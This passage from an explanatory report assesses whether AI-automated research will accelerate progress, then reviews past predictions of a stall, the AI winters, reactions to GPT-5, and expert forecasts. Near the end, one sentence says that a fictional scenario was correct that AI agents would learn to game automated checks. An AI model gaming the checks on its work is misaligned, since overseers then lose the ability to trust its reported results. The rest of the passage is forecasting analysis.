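The role of research compute also affects how to read Anthropic's acceleration. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computing power, since they have more ideas to test. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

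software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI doubles research labour and Anthropic responds by doubling research compute, progress doubles, but labour accounts for only 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Applying this split to METR's 80% share of the acceleration attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute.

The calculation assumes that σ is 1, that the exponents are right, and that Anthropic increased research compute in full proportion to the gain in labour. Such an increase would make sense only if extra computing power cost about the same per unit as before. Anthropic may have added less, because memory chips are scarce and customers compete for the same machines. If AI doubled labour and research compute rose by only 41% in response, AI's share would be 57%. If Anthropic added no compute in response, the share would stay at 80%.

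Anthropic may have bought the chips only because AI had made its researchers more productive, so Tadepalli's argument doesn't show that AI helped less than METR thought. But he identifies research compute as an input that the loop may keep needing. If research compute is fixed, the exponent of 0.55 lowers λ/β from 1.2 to 0.66. Each doubling of A would then multiply the growth rate by 0.79 instead of 1.15, so growth would slow.

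The same formula helps interpret the large productivity gains that Anthropic's staff report. In July, METR (2026) published a note whose author guessed that overall research would run twice as fast once researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. An exponent of 0.55 gives almost the same answer (3.5^0.55 is about 2). With that exponent, the twelvefold gain that staff reported in October would imply that research runs 3.9 times as fast without any extra research compute, about twice what METR measured.

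Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, draws a different lesson from the acceleration. He argues that extra labour has already made research about twice as fast, while computing power grew no faster than before. That would rule out the strongest bottleneck theories, under which extra labour makes little difference unless compute grows faster. In the table above, for instance, labour alone can at most double research effort when σ is 0.5.

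But METR's finding concerned training compute. If research compute also grew faster, as Tadepalli expects, the acceleration would be much weaker evidence against a bottleneck. Davidson still thinks it's plausible that compute will become a limit somewhat later.

### Improvements that work only at large scale

Automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips might also miss some of the best ideas. Multi-query attention, a method that reduces the memory a language model needs, seemed to offer little when researchers introduced it in 2019, because they had tested it mainly on small models that already had enough memory. It later became important in much larger models such as Google's PaLM, as Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* explains.

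Much of what looks like steady progress in algorithms may depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), as reported by Cunningham and colleagues, found that pre-training methods improved efficiency 2.5-fold a year for frontier-scale models but only 1.5-fold for small ones, less than half the rate on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that much of the measured gain may come from applying a handful of scale-dependent methods to larger models, and that most software progress might be progress in data quality.

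If so, part of the past growth in A came from larger training runs, and a company that stopped enlarging its runs would lose that part of the growth. AI researchers might still find methods that help at every scale, or learn to predict from small tests which ideas will work in large models. But past algorithmic progress would be a poor guide to how much research alone can achieve with fixed computing power.

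AI may also be better at improving some parts of the software than others. Cunningham and colleagues show that this can produce a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates and then slows. Suppose training consists of two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total cost by 45%. Making it a hundred times as efficient cuts the total by 49.5%, and even eliminating its cost would cut the total by only 50%. Some methods also have natural limits. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, AI can at most double its efficiency.

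### Do more agents find more ideas?

The case for acceleration usually relies on very large numbers of automated researchers, so it depends on λ. Naam compares the assumptions in several models. In an illustrative model by Eth and Davidson at Forethought, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of papers they write. Chan and colleagues (2026) assume that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast, which corresponds to a λ of about 1.4. That would require researchers to help one another more than they duplicate each other's work.

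Naam considers these assumptions far too generous. He argues that running more agents works well for solving many problems quickly, but that the gains on harder problems shrink rapidly and may stop. In the larger experiments he reviews, returns look logarithmic or worse, so each tenfold increase in agents brings at most the same gain as the last. In the growth model, such returns are too weak to keep up with the difficulty of new ideas, which rises by a fixed percentage with every doubling of efficiency.

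He also notes that token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If experiments rose as a power of token use, the exponent would be about 0.1, so doubling the number of experiments would take about a thousand times as many tokens.

That is too pessimistic as an estimate of λ. Agents use tokens for many things besides starting experiments, and a shortage of chips could limit experiments however good the agents were. Better-chosen experiments would also speed up research, even if agents ran no more of them. The tests on hard problems are more relevant, but they mostly show how well a group of agents solves one problem. A company could instead give each agent a different idea to test, which should reduce duplication.

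OpenAI says about 10,000 agents working at once solved a famous open problem in mathematics, the Navier–Stokes problem, in 88 hours. This shows that a large group can do remarkable work, but without a comparable run using 100 or 1,000 agents, nobody can tell how much the additional agents contributed.

### The case for a strong loop

Davidson, of Forethought, divides the loop into three stages: more capable AI supplies more research labour, labour increases total research effort, and effort produces more capable AI. He thinks METR's assessment shows that the first stage is much stronger than he had believed, since a moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in labour. He raised his estimates of the other two only slightly. Overall, he thinks that whether progress would keep accelerating with fixed computing power "could go either way".

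Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast, even without further acceleration. If AI replaces slow human work in every part of the process, research gets a one-time speedup, even if each later improvement is harder to find.

Cotra (2026) goes further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writing that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, shortened its forecasts after METR's assessment. Davidson says he is less confident than that group.

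According to Noahpinion, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel supports the strong view by comparing AI research with mathematics. Models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but reached the Navier–Stokes result three years later, and he expects the same mixture of persistence and skill to succeed in AI research. The comparison works best for problems that a model can solve by reasoning and check with little compute, and less well for changes to a frontier model, where checking an idea may take thousands of chips.

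The strong case could also hold without a strong software loop. Better models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which improve the next models. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop can push the system past the threshold even if progress from automated research alone would fade. This loop would be slower than a software loop because companies have to build data centres, and a shortage of chips or money could interrupt it.

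All of these arguments for acceleration rely heavily on one company and about one year of data. A one-time increase in speed can't be distinguished from the start of a continuing acceleration until more models are released. The evidence gives good reason to expect faster research while inputs keep growing, but not to expect that AI could replace that growth.

### Measurements that would decide

The most useful figure would be the training compute of models released since 2024. It would show how much recent progress came from better methods, and therefore which row of the efficiency table is most accurate. Cunningham and colleagues also ask companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI agents, since no public data exist on the agents' share. Measuring efficiency at several model sizes would show how much of the gain disappears when training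 runs stop growing.

Estimating how much a more capable model helps researchers requires an experiment. A company could randomly assign its teams an older or a newer model and compare their research results several months later. The result would replace the 9% estimate, which relies on engineers' self-reports.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* likewise argues that settling the dispute requires experiments. A company could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute to find out whether the two are substitutes. Cunningham and colleagues suggest making this cheaper by using AI agents in place of additional staff. They also suggest asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

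Doubling the staff would probably be too small a change to give a clear answer. With equal weights and fixed compute, it raises research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if σ is 2, and managers could hardly tell these apart. Ten times as much labour raises effort to 1.8 times its old level if σ is 0.5 and 4.3 times if σ is 2. A company could test this by giving some teams ten times as many agents, without more compute for experiments, and counting how many of their ideas improve the next model.

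## How have predictions of a stall fared, and what do experts expect now?

Since 2022, critics have announced at least three times that AI was hitting a wall. They were often right that developers' favourite method was producing smaller gains, but the best models kept improving by other means. Many experts doubt that larger models alone will lead to human-level AI, but far fewer expect progress to stop. None of the main assessments gives a probability that it will.

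### The two AI winters

An AI winter is a period when funding and interest collapse after AI fails to deliver what its supporters promised. The first followed the optimism of the 1960s. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Many early programs solved problems by searching through possible sequences of steps. With ten options at each step, a three-step problem has 1,000 sequences and a ten-step problem has 10 billion, so programs that handled small puzzles failed on realistic problems.

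In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI research for Britain's Science Research Council. He concluded that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised, and he named this explosion of possibilities as a main reason. Britain then ended support for AI research at all but a few universities. DARPA, the American military research agency, also cut its AI funding in the mid-1970s.

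The second winter began in the late 1980s with the failure of expert systems, programs that applied hundreds or thousands of if-then rules taken from human specialists. Some saved their owners a lot of money, but staff had to write and update the rules by hand, and the programs could fail badly on cases that no rule covered. Many ran on expensive specialised computers called Lisp machines, whose market collapsed in 1987 once cheaper workstations could run the same software. DARPA cut its AI spending again. Japan's ten-year government programme, the Fifth Generation project, ended in 1992 without reaching its most ambitious goals.

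Research continued through both winters with less money. In 1988, for example, the chess computer Deep Thought became the first to beat a grandmaster in a regular tournament game.

Like the AI industry of the 1980s, today's depends on commercial enthusiasm and specialised hardware, but far more money is at stake. Constantin reports that Stanford's AI100 panel found that the chip maker Nvidia alone accounted for more than 15% of US stock market gains in 2025. The panel also found that AI's economic effects did not yet appear in macroeconomic data or companies' returns.

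A few officials could end most AI research in Britain in 1973, but today's developers have customers, investors and, in some cases, large profits from other businesses. Investors have not lost interest so far. When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, they rose 17% above the offer price, according to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026). Expert systems improved only when people wrote better rules, but today's neural networks can improve when developers give them more data and computing power. Developers can estimate that improvement in advance, which researchers in the 1960s could not do.

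### Marcus's wall of 2022

In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, is the method behind all of today's leading models. Marcus argued that scaling laws were only patterns observed so far and might not last. He also objected that they measured how well a model predicts words, not how well it understands them, and suggested that the field might already be approaching diminishing returns. He proposed combining neural networks with symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic.

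He was right that reliability would remain a problem. In late 2025, Hobbs and colleagues still listed invented facts and poor robustness among the main weaknesses of AI systems. Developers have also adopted something close to his remedy. Models now write and run code and use proof checkers, and both code and proof checkers follow explicit rules. But developers added these tools to large neural networks and kept making the networks more capable.

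Marcus's suggestion that returns might be diminishing is hard to judge because he gave no date or amount, and returns to computing power had always diminished. If he meant that capability would soon level off, he was wrong, because GPT-4 came out a year later and was far better than its predecessors. In April 2024 he argued again that language models had reached diminishing returns. According to Epoch AI, its capabilities index began rising nearly twice as fast that month.

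### The reports of November 2024

The next claims came from inside the industry. In November 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a far smaller improvement on earlier models than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. One employee said Orion might be no better than earlier models at tasks such as coding. OpenAI later released Orion as GPT-4.5.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early advocate of scaling, then told Reuters that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2024) presented this as the end of the bigger-is-better approach and quoted his remark that "the 2010s were the age of scaling". But Sutskever also told Reuters that scaling the right thing now mattered more than ever, so he expected developers to scale something else. He had a commercial interest in saying so, because his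 new company had much less money than its rivals.

Others drew wider conclusions. Hürriyet Daily News' *Is artificial intelligence’s meteoric rise beginning to slow?* said performance improvements were "showing signs of plateauing". Marcus called it a fantasy that continued scaling would turn language models into artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people's general abilities. Scott Stevenson, who runs a legal AI company, said more narrowly that scaling on language data alone would hit a wall. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied "There is no wall" but gave no evidence. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said the rate of improvement pointed to human-level AI by 2026 or 2027.

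| Claim in November 2024 | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Larger pre-training runs bring smaller gains than developers had hoped | Right about GPT-4.5, though pre-training apparently improved models again in 2026 |
| Language data alone will not be enough | Right so far, since reinforcement learning (RL) and longer reasoning brought most of the gains of the next year |
| The performance of AI models is levelling off | Wrong |
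| Human-level AI will arrive by 2026 or 2027 | Undecided, and dependent on the definition |

Evidence against a general plateau was already public when these reports appeared. OpenAI had released an early version of o1, its first reasoning model, two months earlier, and it announced the much stronger o3 in December. Anyone who judged progress by the size of the next pre-trained model would have missed both advances.

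### The reaction to GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 after more than two years of speculation. Many users were disappointed. Marcus called the model overdue, overhyped and underwhelming, and *The New Yorker* published an essay on whether AI might not get much better than this. A technical fault caused some of the disappointment. ChatGPT was supposed to send hard questions to a slower reasoning model, but the switching system broke on launch day, so users often got weaker answers than GPT-5 could give.

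People's judgement of GPT-5 also depended on which model they compared it with. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), GPT-5 scored about 24 points higher than GPT-4 but only 3 points higher than o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier. A regular user of o3 could reasonably see GPT-5 as a small step.

The critics were therefore right that GPT-5 fell short of the hopes raised by its name, and that OpenAI had not repeated the leap in scale from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But those who concluded that AI had reached a plateau were wrong, since GPT-6 Astra scored 17 points higher 13 months later.

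### Doubts about scaling are not forecasts of a stall

Much of the confusion comes from conflating the claim that scaling up current methods will not produce human-level AI with the claim that progress will stall. The first could be true even if progress continued. For example, a model could get better every year and take over much of office work, yet never learn from experience as flexibly as a person does.

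The best-known survey result is about the first claim. In early 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. 76% of them thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would lead to AGI. Because the question was about reaching AGI, the result doesn't measure how likely a stall is. The survey also predates most of the growth in RL, and it is unclear whether respondents counted RL and longer reasoning as scaling or as something new.

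Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, also makes the first claim. In September 2026 he said that large language models were "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He favours models that learn how the physical world behaves by predicting what will happen in it. If he is right, language models may eventually reach a ceiling, but he has not shown how high it is or when they will reach it.

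One argument does connect the two claims. Hobbs and colleagues describe the view that models mainly memorise text and fill in the gaps between things they have seen, so their vast knowledge hides weak reasoning. If so, progress could stall until someone invents a method that learns more from less data. They also cite evidence against this view, including studies of models' internal workings that found signs of new abstract concepts. But models still struggle with systematic reasoning unlike anything in their training data, so the question remains open.

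### Scenarios from governments and institutions

Hobbs and colleagues give the most detailed public description of a stall. They compare it to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots because drag rises sharply near the speed of sound. They compare a slowdown to the discovery of antibiotics. Scientists found many new ones between the 1940s and 1960s, then fewer as they used up the easy finds.

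They also estimated the length of task that AI systems would complete at least half the time in mid-2030. For a stall, they assumed task lengths would level off at twice what they were at the time of the study. For a slowdown, they assumed each doubling would take 30% longer.

| Type of task | Length in 2030 if progress stalls | Length in 2030 if progress slows |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced science questions | 1 day | More than a month |
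| Hard mathematics problems | 3 hours | 17 days |
| Software engineering | 4 hours | 2 days |
| Using a computer | 3 minutes | 3 hours |
| Navigating websites | 4 minutes | 1 hour |
| Controlling a simulated robot arm | 3 minutes | 1 hour |

In software, models have already passed the level for a stall, since even the lower end of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 hours. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of a working week is longer than two working days and not far short of two 24-hour days, so it is at or near the level for a slowdown, almost four years early. A stall could still begin at any time, but software ability would level off higher than Hobbs and colleagues imagined. Their low estimates for computer use are harder to dismiss, because models have lagged far behind on those tasks.

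They argue that progress could stall because models' reasoning may not carry over from mathematics and code to other subjects, and because a major invention to replace the current approach may not come along. They also argue against this scenario, saying that some new methods are likely to appear by 2030 and that further scaling should bring at least small improvements even if it disappoints. The experts they consulted had little confidence in their own ability to predict the pace of progress.

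The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise says that by 2030 progress could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. The two reports are not fully independent, because Hobbs and colleagues thank the Safety Report's writing team for its input. In one of the UK Government's scenarios, "Slow Burn", progress slows and AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks by 2030. All three documents are meant to help governments prepare for different futures, and none identifies which is most likely.

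In the fictional scenario "Plateau", CFG imagined that models would still struggle with basic reasoning in 2026 while American investment stalled. Neither has happened, although the scenario was right that agents would learn to game automated checks.

### Stanford's two verdicts

The AI100 study, based at Stanford University, asks a panel of experts to assess the state of AI every five years. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired the 12-member panel for the third report, published on 10 November 2026. The report's first takeaway is that scaling drove the main advances of the past five years but is now running into limits on data and computing power (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*). Constantin adds that high-quality new data is running short and that computing power for frontier models costs too much.

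The panel expects developers to change their methods rather than stall. It thinks the next phase will rely on better algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. Its last takeaway, as Smith summarises it, is that few people foresaw the progress of the past five years, and that the next five should be just as surprising if the pace holds, though the panel gives no probability of that.

Another Stanford publication from the same year, HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), is much more confident. Its first takeaway is that AI capability "is not plateauing" but accelerating. The two publications are compatible, because the first is mainly about the limits of a method and the index is mainly about results. But one of the index's examples is weak. It cites a rise from 60% to nearly 100% in one year on SWE-bench Verified, the coding test in which OpenAI found many faulty tasks and signs that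 models had seen some of the problems in training. A score near 100% may therefore partly reflect memorised answers.

### How well have forecasters done?

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. One surprise doesn't prove that a forecaster was badly calibrated, but in 2026 the institute reported that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its current panel is substantially underestimating progress.

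Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reached a similar conclusion by scoring forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but someone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done quite well. In March 2025, Todd correctly predicted that pre-training, RL, longer reasoning and better agent software would all keep working, but the forecast's figures for the end of 2026 were too low.

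Eighteen months is a short test, and progress was fast during that period, which favours the boldest forecasts. Naam compares forecasts with the tasks that AI companies' own staff delegate to AI, and reaches almost the opposite verdict. He notes that, according to influential forecasts, AI should by 2027 be completing tasks that take people years. Both verdicts can be right, because forecasters can underestimate test scores and overestimate how soon those scores will lead to useful work.

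Toby Ord has made the most direct forecast of a slowdown. He expects "appreciable slowing" from 2027, though not a stall. That date has not arrived, but AI kept improving steadily for another year after he gave a similar warning in October 2025, which is a reason for some doubt.

At the other extreme, the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward by five months after METR's report on Anthropic. The Business Times reports that the group expects a superhuman AI researcher by 2027 and sees a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. That leaves a substantial chance of slower progress, but the figures don't show how likely the group thinks a stall is.

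The median expert on the institute's 2026 panel saw an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100. The definition was demanding, requiring AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. If AGI arrives before 2100, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. For experts, multiplying 80% by one half gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The other 60% includes steady progress that takes longer, temporary slowdowns and a permanent stall, and this panel's answers also don't separate them.
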